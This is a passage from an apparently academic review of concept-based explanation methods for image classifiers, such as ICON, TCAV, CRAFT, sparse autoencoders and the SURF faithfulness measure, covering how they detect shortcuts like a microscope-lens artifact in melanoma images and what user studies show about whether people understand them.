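The first stage is a standard statistical technique called partial least squares. The program finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as much as possible. It then removes what this pair accounts for from the activations and the labels, and finds the next pair in what is left. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1 per cent.

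The second stage divides the credit for each pair. The program ranks the labels by the size of their weights in the pair and adds them to a regression one by one. Each label gets credit only for the variance that the labels before it have not already explained. The final share for concept k is

share of concept k = Σᵢ (strength of pair i in the layer × extra variance from concept k) / total variance of the layer

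where the strength is the sum of squared coefficients for rebuilding the layer's activations from the pair. The shares of all the concepts and the class, together with the unexplained remainder, add up to 1.

The ranking determines which of two labels is credited with the variance they share. Suppose that a layer has one activation, which follows the diagnosis "melanoma" exactly, and that the presence of a microscope lens in the picture has a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma. A regression on the lens alone would explain 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance. ICON ranks melanoma first, so it attributes 100 per cent of the variance to melanoma and none to the lens.

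This is the right answer here, but the rule can turn a small difference in weight into a large difference in credit. Suppose the activation is 0.51 × melanoma + 0.49 × lens, with both on the same scale. The two contribute almost equally, yet melanoma comes first and gets 90 per cent of the variance, while the lens gets 10. Swapping the weights would give the lens the 90 per cent. Rane and colleagues are open about having chosen this rule, which they did because no calculation can determine which of two correlated labels should get credit for the variance they share, and because they wanted to reduce false alarms.

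### Simulated pictures with known importance

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues generated small pictures made of simple shapes and trained 90 networks to predict a yes-or-no outcome from them. They created a pool of 100 labelled concepts, of which only 15 affected the pictures. Sixty of the other 85 were correlated with one of those 15, so a method that treats correlation as importance would wrongly rate them as important. For each network, they drew 30 concepts at random and gave every method the same 30.

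The researchers calculated each concept's true importance from how much of a layer's variance came from changing that concept in the program that generated the images. They scaled the true and estimated importances so that each set added up to 1, then took half the sum of the absolute differences between them. An error of 0.34 means that a method gave 34 per cent of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

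| Layer | ICON's error | Best other method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Among the other methods in the table, the best at the first layer was a regression on one concept at a time. At the other two layers, the best was measuring how much fit a regression on all the concepts loses when one is left out. TCAV's scores, which come from concept vectors, were no better than these at the two inner layers. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of TCAV's error comes from the comparison itself, since TCAV was not designed to give shares of variance.

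ICON's main advantage was on concepts with no influence on the classifier. When their correlation with a real concept rose from 0 to 0.6, their measured importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON.

However, the results for the inner layers show what the networks encode more than what they rely on. In the first layer of the table, 72 to 84 per cent of the true importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the picture but had nothing to do with the outcome. The networks then discarded these concepts, and their share fell to 1 to 2 per cent at the logit. A method could therefore score well at the first layer only by assigning most of the importance to concepts that hardly affected the output. At the logit, importance does mean influence on the output, and ICON did no better there than an ordinary regression. Rane and colleagues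 advise users to follow a concept through the layers to see whether it is still important at the end.

### An artifact the network never saw

For a test on photographs, Rane and colleagues used a public collection of about 25,000 close-up pictures of skin conditions. They excluded 795 pictures in which a microscope lens was naturally visible. They then made versions of the collection with an artificial lens inserted into 0 to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained one network on each version.

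They measured each network's reliance on the lens by comparing its accuracy on pictures with and without the insertions. The gap grew from 0.2 percentage points at the 10 per cent level to 7.0 at the 90 per cent level. Because accuracy is averaged over nine diagnoses and only melanomas had the lens, a gap of 7 points means that the share of melanomas the network recognised fell by about 60 percentage points once the lens was gone. ICON's share for the lens at the logits rose with the gap, from about 0 to 43 per cent of the part that the labels explained.

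The harder test was for false alarms. Rane and colleagues took the clean network, which was trained without pictures of a lens, and audited it with pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens was below 1 per cent at the last two layers every time. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent, and the scores from concept vectors stayed high throughout. In a similar test, they added a timestamp to some of the pictures with a lens and audited a network trained without timestamps. ICON's score for the timestamp was again below 1 per cent. The score was about 9 per cent with mean-difference vectors and ranged from 0.5 to 11 per cent with vectors from a linear classifier.

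Rane and colleagues calculated these last figures from TCAV scores in two steps. They first converted each score q to |q − 0.5| / 0.5, so that 0.5 became 0, while 0 and 1 both became 1. A concept that counts strongly against a class therefore looks as important as one that counts strongly for it. They then divided each concept's result by the total for all 18 labels, nine artifacts and nine diagnoses. A method that couldn't distinguish the labels would give each of them 5.6 per cent, so 9 per cent is less than twice an equal share. The division isn't the only cause of the false alarms, though, because the scores were already well above zero before it.

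The choice of pictures explains much of the failure. Every picture with an artificial lens showed a melanoma, but most pictures without one did not. A vector fitted to separate the two sets will point partly towards melanoma, just as the vector for "grass" pointed partly towards stripes. The network uses the signs of melanoma, so "lens" gets a high score.

One gap in the evidence for ICON is that a lens may still affect the output of a network trained without lens images. The dark ring around the picture could shift the output by accident, as pale sand might for the wolf classifier. Rane and colleagues assume that the lens's true importance to this network is zero. They could check this by testing the network on the same melanomas with and without the lens.

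A method that always credited shared variance to the diagnosis would pass the false-alarm test perfectly, even if it missed real shortcuts. Testing for missed shortcuts requires a network that does use the lens, audited with pictures in which lens and melanoma nearly always appear together. But the results for networks that use the lens all come from pictures with a correlation of only 0.30. At that level there is little shared variance for ICON's rule to assign, so these results don't show whether it would overlook a real shortcut at 0.94.

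Some support comes from a network that Rane and colleagues trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and ICON attributed more of its output to the person's sex than to any other concept. When they trained a new network on data with equal proportions of men and women among drinkers and non-drinkers, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. Most of the first network's advantage over guessing had evidently depended on the correlation of 0.23 between sex and drinking.

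Rane and colleagues acknowledge other limits of ICON. It detects only linear relationships, so it underestimates concepts that the network encodes non-linearly. It also can't find a concept that nobody has labelled. The unexplained share can indicate that something is missing, but not whether the cause is an unlisted concept or a non-linear one. In the skin-cancer networks, this share was about 80 per cent or more at every inner layer. Because ICON observes the network without changing it, Rane and colleagues advise users to treat its results as hypotheses to test.

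### Choosing examples within one class

Analysts who want to keep using concept vectors have a simpler remedy. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) advise taking all the examples, with and without the shortcut, from the same class. They explain that when a shortcut is correlated with the class, a vector fitted to pictures from all the classes represents a mixture of the shortcut and the genuine signs of the class. This applies both to the covariance-based vectors that Pahde and colleagues recommend and to those from linear classifiers.

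In the grass example, the analyst would compare zebras on grass with zebras on bare ground. Both groups have the same amount of stripes on average, so the difference between them is (0, 1) instead of (0.5, 1). The sensitivity to "grass" is then 0, because it no longer includes the effect of the stripes. For the skin-cancer networks, the analyst would compare melanomas with and without a lens.

Delzer and Bender argue for this advice on choosing examples but do not test it. Their experiments compare ways of repairing classifiers that have learned a shortcut. Their argument depends on both groups of pictures being typical of the class in every other respect. Someone also has to label the shortcut in enough pictures, and there may be only a handful of exceptions when the correlation is very strong.

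If every melanoma picture shows the lens and no other picture does, no class has pictures both with and without it. The analyst then has to make the missing pictures by painting the lens out of some melanoma pictures or pasting it onto pictures of harmless moles. The analyst can then run the edited pictures through the classifier and see whether its answer changes.

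## How can faithfulness be measured when the true reasons are unknown?

Most classifiers have no deliberately planted shortcut, so researchers don't know in advance which concepts they rely on. They therefore test an explanation against the classifier's output. In a deletion test, they remove the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. In a surrogate test, they try to calculate the output from the explanation alone and measure the error. They use both tests mainly on discovered concepts, which an algorithm finds without human labels.

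### Finding concepts without labels

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, starts with about 50 pictures of one class. It cuts each picture into segments at three sizes, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It stretches every segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network and groups segments that produce similar activations. It then drops segments that fit their group poorly and gives each group a TCAV score. For police vans, the top groups included tyres and the police logo.

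ACE assigns each segment to exactly one group, so it can't describe a patch as a mixture of concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow mixtures. Their program takes crops of the pictures that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, and approximates the activations of each crop as a sum:

activations ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + …

Each w is a concept's direction and each u is the amount of that concept in the crop. None of these numbers can be negative. If w₁ = (1, 0, 2) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1), a crop with amounts of 2 and 3 has activations of (2, 3, 7). The program searches for the directions and amounts that give the smallest error over all the crops. If a concept makes no sense to the analyst, the program can split it into simpler ones by repeating the process at an earlier layer, using only the crops that show the concept most strongly.

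A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does a similar job. It turns the activations into a long list of amounts, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero ones. Fel and colleagues' later paper on unifying these methods shows that clustering, factorising and sparse autoencoders all approximate activations by amounts and directions, and differ only in the restrictions they place on those numbers. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) repeats this point.

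Because a network can encode a concept without relying on it, each method also needs an importance score. CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves each concept, called its total Sobol index. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a logit and everything after the chosen layer is linear. Each index is then the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of the squares, which gives 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29. Squaring removes the sign, so the concept that contributes −2 ranks second in importance even though it counts against the class.

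### Removing the top concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A program cut each picture into segments, matched every segment to the nearest concept and removed the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important. Inception V3 misclassified more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had previously got right once the top five concepts were gone. It reached about 80 per cent of its original accuracy when shown only those five.

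CRAFT's deletion test works on activations instead of pixels. The program sets a concept's amount to zero, rebuilds the activations from the other concepts and passes them to the rest of the network. On more than 100,000 images, the logit fell faster when Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. Tied TCAV scores may account for some of this advantage, because a single TCAV vector scores only 0 or 1 near the output.

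Researchers usually summarise such a test by the area under the curve, which is roughly the average output as concepts are removed. Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 3 and 1 to a logit of 9. Removing the largest first takes the logit from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0, with an average of 3.5. Removing the smallest first takes it from 9 to 8, then 5, then 0, with an average of 5.5. The lower average shows that the first ranking is better.

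This procedure tests only the order of the concepts. An explanation that assigned importances of 500, 3 and 1 would score as well as one that assigned the correct 5, 3 and 1. The procedure also can't separate good methods when the chosen layer is near the output. Fel and colleagues prove that when everything after that layer is linear, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times amount all produce the best possible ranking.

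### Two objections to deletion

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that deletion tests are unreliable for two reasons. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without disturbing others. If an analyst paints a police logo grey, a logo-shaped patch remains on the side of the van. Similarly, setting the activation for "stripes" to zero may leave traces of stripes in a concept called "mane" and may also remove some information about the animal's outline.

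*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a check for this kind of side effect in sparse autoencoders. The analyst feeds in an input with only one known feature, removes the matching concept, and divides the fall in that feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the removal affected its target about as much as it affected the other features on average. But the check requires a list of the input's true features, which photographs don't come with.

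Kumar and Ahuja's second objection is that the altered input may be unlike any image in the network's training data. If accuracy falls when grey holes replace a zebra's stripes, the cause may be the missing stripes or the holes. They also cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature. A deletion test on such a model would measure the changed behaviour instead of the model's dependence on that feature.

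Rebuilt activations can be far from the real ones even before anyone deletes a concept. Fel and colleagues found that, at the last layer of a ResNet-50, activations rebuilt with the kind of factorisation CRAFT uses had a relative error of 0.57, so the error was more than half the size of the real activations.

An unnatural input doesn't always make a network's prediction wrong, though. Ghorbani and colleagues scattered pieces of a class's four most important concepts over blank pictures, and the network classified more than 80 per cent of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes. They also compared deleting concepts in order of importance with deleting them in random and reverse order. A random control helps because it makes the picture unnatural too, but the comparison is fair only if both deletions remove similar amounts of the picture.

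The second objection does not apply when everything after the deletion is linear. A linear head applies the same weights to every input, however unusual, so the fall in the logit is exactly the deleted concept's contribution. But an analyst could have read that contribution from the weights without deleting anything. Deletion can reveal something new only at earlier layers, where the objection does apply.

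### Swapping concepts inside a network

An analyst can also replace the amount of a concept in one picture with its amount in another, instead of setting it to zero. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this with a network that classifies faces as real or digitally manipulated. They found 16 concepts using the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues, which learns a reading and a writing direction for each concept.

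The program splits a picture's activations into a neutral part, where every concept detector is exactly between yes and no, and the concept amounts along the writing directions. It then combines the neutral part of one picture with the concept amounts from another. Suppose the writing directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first picture has a neutral part of (1, 1), and the second has concept amounts of 0 and 3. The combined activations are (1, 4). If the concepts carry the information the network uses, the network's answer for the combined activations should match its answer for the second picture.

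It did so 87.34 per cent of the time. However, about 78 per cent of the test pictures are fake, so many pairs would get the same answer even without a swap. If Vanian and colleagues chose pairs at random and the network's answers have the same proportions as the test pictures, a swap that did nothing would score about 66 per cent. To reach 87.34 per cent, the swap must then have worked on at least 63 per cent of the pairs with different answers. That is reasonable evidence that the concepts matter, but weaker than 87.34 per cent suggests. Vanian and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

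In a second test, they took pictures that the network had misclassified and added or removed concepts to correct the answer. This worked 99.8 per cent of the time. But they chose concepts to which the network was already known to be highly sensitive, and there were only two possible answers, so a large enough push along almost any direction that favours the other answer would work. The test shows that these concepts can change the network's answer, but not that they caused the original mistakes.

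Swapping partly answers the first objection, because the new amounts come from a real picture and nobody has to decide what "no concept" looks like. If much of the relevant information had stayed in the neutral part, the network's answer would have followed the first picture more often. But the method for finding the concepts also fits the directions so that the network is undecided when the concept detectors are. Some of the success in swapping may come from this fitting. The second objection remains, because combining one face's neutral part with another's concept amounts may give a result that no real photograph would produce.

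Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make it easier to see what an edit has changed. They point out that a different prediction doesn't identify the visual property behind it. They change one sparse-autoencoder concept in a patch of the picture by adding only the difference to the original activations:

new activations = original activations + (γ − 1) × amount × direction

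Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, and setting γ = 0 subtracts the concept's whole contribution. The program edits the original activations instead of replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructions, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the test. A decoder then turns the edited activations into a picture, so an analyst can look for side effects.

To check whether these pictures help, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a commercial AI model, which of two new photographs would activate a concept more. For one network on CUB, the model was right 70.3 per cent of the time when given examples with high and low activations, and 71.4 per cent when also given the decoded pictures. For the same network on ImageNet, accuracy fell slightly with the decoded pictures, from 76.9 to 76.2 per cent. The decoded pictures are a modest help. The decoder may also add details that the edit did not cause.

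### Removing concepts from CLIP's scores

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tested removal on CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of each class. The paper's method, EZPC, scores both the picture and the class name on each of 4,751 phrases, such as "has feathers". It multiplies the two scores for each phrase and adds the products to get a class score.

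They subtracted the ten largest products from the score and checked whether the predicted class changed. In 5,000 trials on 100 ImageNet classes, it changed 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent when they removed ten phrases at random. They conclude that CLIP uses these concepts causally.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it subtracts terms from EZPC's own sum and leaves CLIP untouched. Removing the ten largest terms from a sum must lower it at least as much as removing any other ten. The test avoids both objections to deletion, since removal has an exact meaning and no network receives a strange input, but only because it doesn't intervene on CLIP, the network EZPC is meant to explain.

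EZPC's agreement with CLIP is better evidence of faithfulness. They gave the same class for 92.9 per cent of pictures with 100 ImageNet classes, but for only 72.4 per cent with all 1,000. The removal results also show that a short list of concepts explains little. After Ozdemir and colleagues removed the top ten concepts, the other 4,741 still produced the same answer 83 per cent of the time.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

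In a surrogate test, the analyst calculates an output from the explanation and compares it with the network's output, without changing the picture or the network. Researchers who build sparse autoencoders more often measure how well the autoencoders reconstruct the activations, but the size of the reconstruction error doesn't determine its effect on the network's output. If a class has weights of (10, 0), an error of 0.1 in the first activation changes the class's logit by 1, while an error of 1 in the second doesn't change it.

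Kumar and Ahuja propose a surrogate test called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). They argue that the calculation should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning that a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the answer. It should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances, and compare the results for all classes. For the last layer, the formula for class i is

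rebuilt logitᵢ = Σₖ importanceᵢₖ × amountᵢₖ

For instance, if "striped" has an importance of 1.5 and an amount of 2, and "mane" has an importance of 0.5 and an amount of 1, the rebuilt zebra logit is 3.5. SURF then computes two errors for each picture and averages them over the test set:

logit error = (1 / number of classes) × Σᵢ |logitᵢ − rebuilt logitᵢ|

probability error = ½ × Σᵢ |probabilityᵢ − rebuilt probabilityᵢ|

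Suppose the network's logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, and the rebuilt logits are 3.5, 1.5 and 0. The logit error is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.33. The network's probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the rebuilt probabilities are 0.86, 0.12 and 0.03. The probability error is about 0.08. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the network does.

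Kumar and Ahuja use both logits and probabilities because each has a weakness. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. Probabilities have a fixed scale but depend mostly on the top class, so an explanation can do well on them while getting the other logits wrong.

### The randomisation check

A measure of faithfulness should give worse scores to worse explanations. To test whether a measure does this, Kumar and Ahuja built one explanation that is perfect by design. It has one concept for each class. The concept's direction is the direction of that class's weight vector, and its importance is the vector's length, so the explanation exactly copies the last layer. They then made it worse by replacing the importances with random numbers, and worse again by replacing the directions as well.

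They scored all three with SURF and two earlier measures. The measure from ICE, a method that factorises activations much as CRAFT does, rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the original last layer. The measure from ConceptSHAP trains a small network to do the rebuilding. The network under test was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. Each cell gives the share of pictures with the right top class, then the probability error.

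| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's measure failed because it ignores importances, and so gave a perfect score to an explanation whose importances were meaningless. ConceptSHAP's measure scored random directions higher than perfect ones. It has about a million trained parameters, which can make up for a bad explanation, much as a trained classifier can make up for random vectors in a post-hoc bottleneck.

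SURF passed, but the check suits it well because SURF's formula has the same form as the last layer that the perfect explanation copies. The probability error barely separated explanations with the right concepts but random importances (0.862) from those whose directions were random too (0.883). The logit error separated them somewhat better, at 2.70 and 3.17.

### Benchmark results

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. Besides the methods already described, they tested MCD, HU-MCD and CDISCO. In MCD, a concept can consist of several directions. HU-MCD is a variant of MCD that starts from image segments, and CDISCO uses another kind of factorisation.

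| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation across classes | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

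Even the best method, the sparse autoencoder, puts almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. CRAFT's probability error is close to that of a random explanation (0.883), yet CRAFT picks the network's top class for nine out of ten pictures.

An explanation can pick the same top class as the network and still have a large probability error, because the top class only has to be slightly ahead. Suppose the network gives one class a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 100 classes 0.001. An explanation that rebuilds that class's logit as 1 and all the others as 0 gets the top class right. But those logits give the class a probability of only 0.026, an error of 0.87, which makes a confident network look almost undecided.

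In this example, multiplying the rebuilt logits by 6.8 would remove the error, but SURF uses each method's importances without rescaling them. This seems to put CRAFT at a disadvantage, because its Sobol indices are shares of variation between 0 and 1, not weights for calculating a logit. ICE has a similar disadvantage because its importances are TCAV scores. For MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the network's own weights. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a method's importances were designed to be added up.

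The wrong scale can't be CRAFT's only problem. Multiplying every rebuilt logit by the same number wouldn't change their order, but CRAFT's rank correlation of 0.068 means its ranking of the 101 classes is almost unrelated to the network's. Kumar and Ahuja suggest this happens because CRAFT, like most of the other methods, finds each class's concepts using only pictures of that class. The amounts of those concepts are then unreliable for pictures of other classes, which affects 100 of the 101 logits for every picture. The sparse autoencoder instead learns 505 concepts shared by all classes.

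The sparse autoencoder's lead varies with the network and the task. In the supplement to Kumar and Ahuja's paper, its probability error is 0.226 for an Inception V3 and 0.567 for a VGG11. This error is the lowest for both networks, but the autoencoder's top class matches the VGG11's for only 62.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 93.7 per cent for ICE. In a test on about 40 facial attributes, MCD had a lower logit error than the autoencoder. For a network that estimates people's ages, the autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.14 years.

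SURF and deletion tests can also rank methods differently. HU-MCD had beaten MCD on a deletion test, but it does better on SURF only when both methods use few concepts. The choice of test should depend on what the explanation gives its readers. A deletion test with a random control suits a ranked list, while SURF suits a set of numbers that readers are meant to add up.

### Limits of SURF

SURF works only at the last layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum. At earlier layers, the path from concepts to logits is not linear, so a weighted sum could fail even if the concepts were right. SURF also assumes that readers multiply each concept's importance by its amount and add the results. Readers who look only at the names of the top few concepts would be unaffected by a wrong scale, but they would also miss much of the benefit of a low error.

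SURF can't test TCAV in its usual form either, because SURF needs a set of concepts that together account for the logits. An analyst who uses TCAV to test the concept of stripes gets a score for that concept only.

A low SURF error doesn't show that the concepts mean anything to people. The perfect explanation in the randomisation check has a single concept for "zebra", which is the network's entire zebra direction. It amounts to saying that the network answered "zebra" because its activations looked like a zebra's. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of whether people can understand the concepts.

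## Can people tell from concept explanations what a classifier relies on?

There is little evidence that people can tell from concept explanations what a classifier relies on. In one study, people who saw TCAV scores rejected a classifier that used a shortcut, but only when the researchers had warned them that it might use one. In another, people who saw discovered concepts did worse than chance. These studies test the explanation and its reader together, so a poor result can come from a bad explanation, people misreading it, or both.

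### The caption study and its missing comparison

Kim and colleagues tested whether people could learn from saliency maps what the researchers had learned from TCAV scores about the networks trained on captioned pictures. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used two of the networks, one trained with every caption correct and one with every caption replaced by a random word. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

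Workers shown the maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Fifty workers doing six tasks each make about 300 judgements, too few to distinguish 52 per cent from guessing. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw maps from the network with correct captions thought the caption mattered more. Workers were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

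Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, but they compare the workers' reading of saliency maps with their own reading of TCAV scores. They don't describe any workers who saw the scores. Citing the same experiment, a 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues nevertheless reports that users were "almost always" right when given TCAV scores, but gives no percentage or number of participants.

The review also differs from the original paper in reporting 52 per cent of judgements as 52 per cent of users, and in describing one network as depending on the caption and the other on the object. Been Kim is an author of both papers, so the claim may come from a comparison the original paper left out. Without a description of that comparison, the claim shouldn't count as evidence that people do better with TCAV.

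Even a carefully run TCAV group would have had an easier task, because people could practically read the answer off a chart that gives 0.9 for "cab picture" and 0.2 for "cab caption". If they got it right, that would show they can read the chart, but whether they were right about the network would depend on whether the scores were accurate.

### Discovered concepts against plain examples

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, gave participants a harder task with a known answer. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. When the legs were in between, colour helped to predict the class, because Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also tended to differ between the animals, while background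 colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

The researchers trained a classifier on these pictures, then changed one attribute at a time to see how often the classifier's answer flipped. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed the answers of 192. After watching tutorial videos, each participant saw one kind of explanation and said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

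One group saw only example pictures, 50 in total, sorted into five columns by the classifier's logit. A second group saw altered pictures in which an animal changed step by step as the logit rose or fell. The third group saw five discovered concepts, each shown in pictures with the matching regions highlighted. The last three columns of the table show how many participants in each group gave the right answer.

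| Attribute | Answers that flip when it changes | Right answer | Example pictures | Altered pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6% | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
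| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concepts group scored below both the 50 per cent expected from guessing and the 60 per cent expected from calling every attribute relevant, so the explanations seem to have misled people. About 81 per cent of this group called the background relevant, but fewer than half called the legs relevant.

The participants' written reasons explain part of this. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One argued that if the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and the nearby part of the spine, but at least the whole animal was highlighted in every picture. Colour, block shape and leg position all occupy the same area, so a highlight over the animal cannot show which one the classifier relies on. Sixt and colleagues predicted this problem before collecting the data. This overlap doesn't explain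 why so many people chose the background.

The right answers are debatable for the weaker attributes. Changing the posture flips nearly as many of the classifier's predictions as changing the block shape. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant but not posture, because changing the shape tends to push the logit in a predictable direction, whereas changing the posture pushes it either way. If reliance means only that the output would change, the classifier relied slightly on posture too. The right answer is clear for the legs, though, and on that attribute the concepts group was still 40 percentage points behind the group that saw example pictures.

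This is strong evidence against one way of presenting discovered concepts, but it provides little evidence about TCAV. The concepts had no names or importance scores, and the amount of each concept in a picture correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34). Better concepts might have helped. An analyst using TCAV could also have tested "blue" directly instead of inferring it from highlighted animals.

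The altered pictures did best at revealing the colour shortcut, which more than 40 per cent of people missed with plain examples. But they also changed the background very slightly along with the animal, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this concluded that the background was relevant.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

Another way to test understanding is to have people predict the classifier's output. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with 125 Mechanical Turk workers and a scene classifier. The explanations listed concepts with weights fitted to reproduce the classifier's outputs, such as a positive weight for "bed" and a negative one for "sofa".

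Each participant saw a photograph and ticked the concepts they could see in it. As they ticked, the program added up the weights and displayed a score for each of four possible scenes. The participant then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of a list of concepts.

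| Explanation | Participants | Concepts in the picture that people ticked | Accuracy in predicting the scene | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

All four groups did much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the concepts gave little or no advantage over examples. If the standard deviations in the paper describe differences between participants, the gap of 4.8 percentage points between the group shown 8 concepts and the group shown examples has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Longer lists of concepts took participants more time but did not improve their predictions.

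Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures for concepts from people's ticks, taking the highest-scoring scene as the prediction. They used only photographs for which perfect ticking would give the classifier's answer, so the missing 35 points or so come from people overlooking concepts or seeing ones that weren't in the labels. Because the program did the arithmetic, nobody had to understand why the classifier scored one scene above another.

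For the same reason, the study can't show whether people would notice a shortcut. A participant could follow the weighted list perfectly and still be wrong about what the classifier relies on.

In a second part of the study, participants saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the classifier and chose the length they preferred. Twenty-eight per cent chose 8 concepts, 33 per cent 16, 21 per cent 32 and only 6 per cent 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the usual bottleneck models for birds. This limit reflects the preferences of people with little experience of machine learning. The researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list to get a closer match.

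### A benefit from saliency maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that explanations can help, but they tested six kinds of saliency map and no concept explanations. Other researchers have nonetheless cited the study as support for concept explanations. For example, Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, list it among studies in which concept explanations helped people detect a classifier's biases.

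Their design is stricter than Ramaswamy and colleagues' because participants saw no explanations during the test. The 1,150 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. To succeed, they had to learn a rule that also applied to the new pictures.

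One of the tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. It misclassified half the pictures shown, so recognising the animal did not help people predict its answers. By the third round, people who had seen no maps predicted its answers correctly 62.9 per cent of the time, while people who had seen maps from GradCAM, the most helpful method, reached 84.1 per cent. A control group saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each picture without using the classifier, and scored 61.4 per cent. The improvement therefore came from the information the maps gave about the classifier, not from people paying more attention to highlighted pictures.

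Some maps also helped people predict how a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, but none helped with a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect the maps failed there because of a known weakness of saliency maps, which show which regions of an image matter to the classifier but not what matters in those regions. In their data, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

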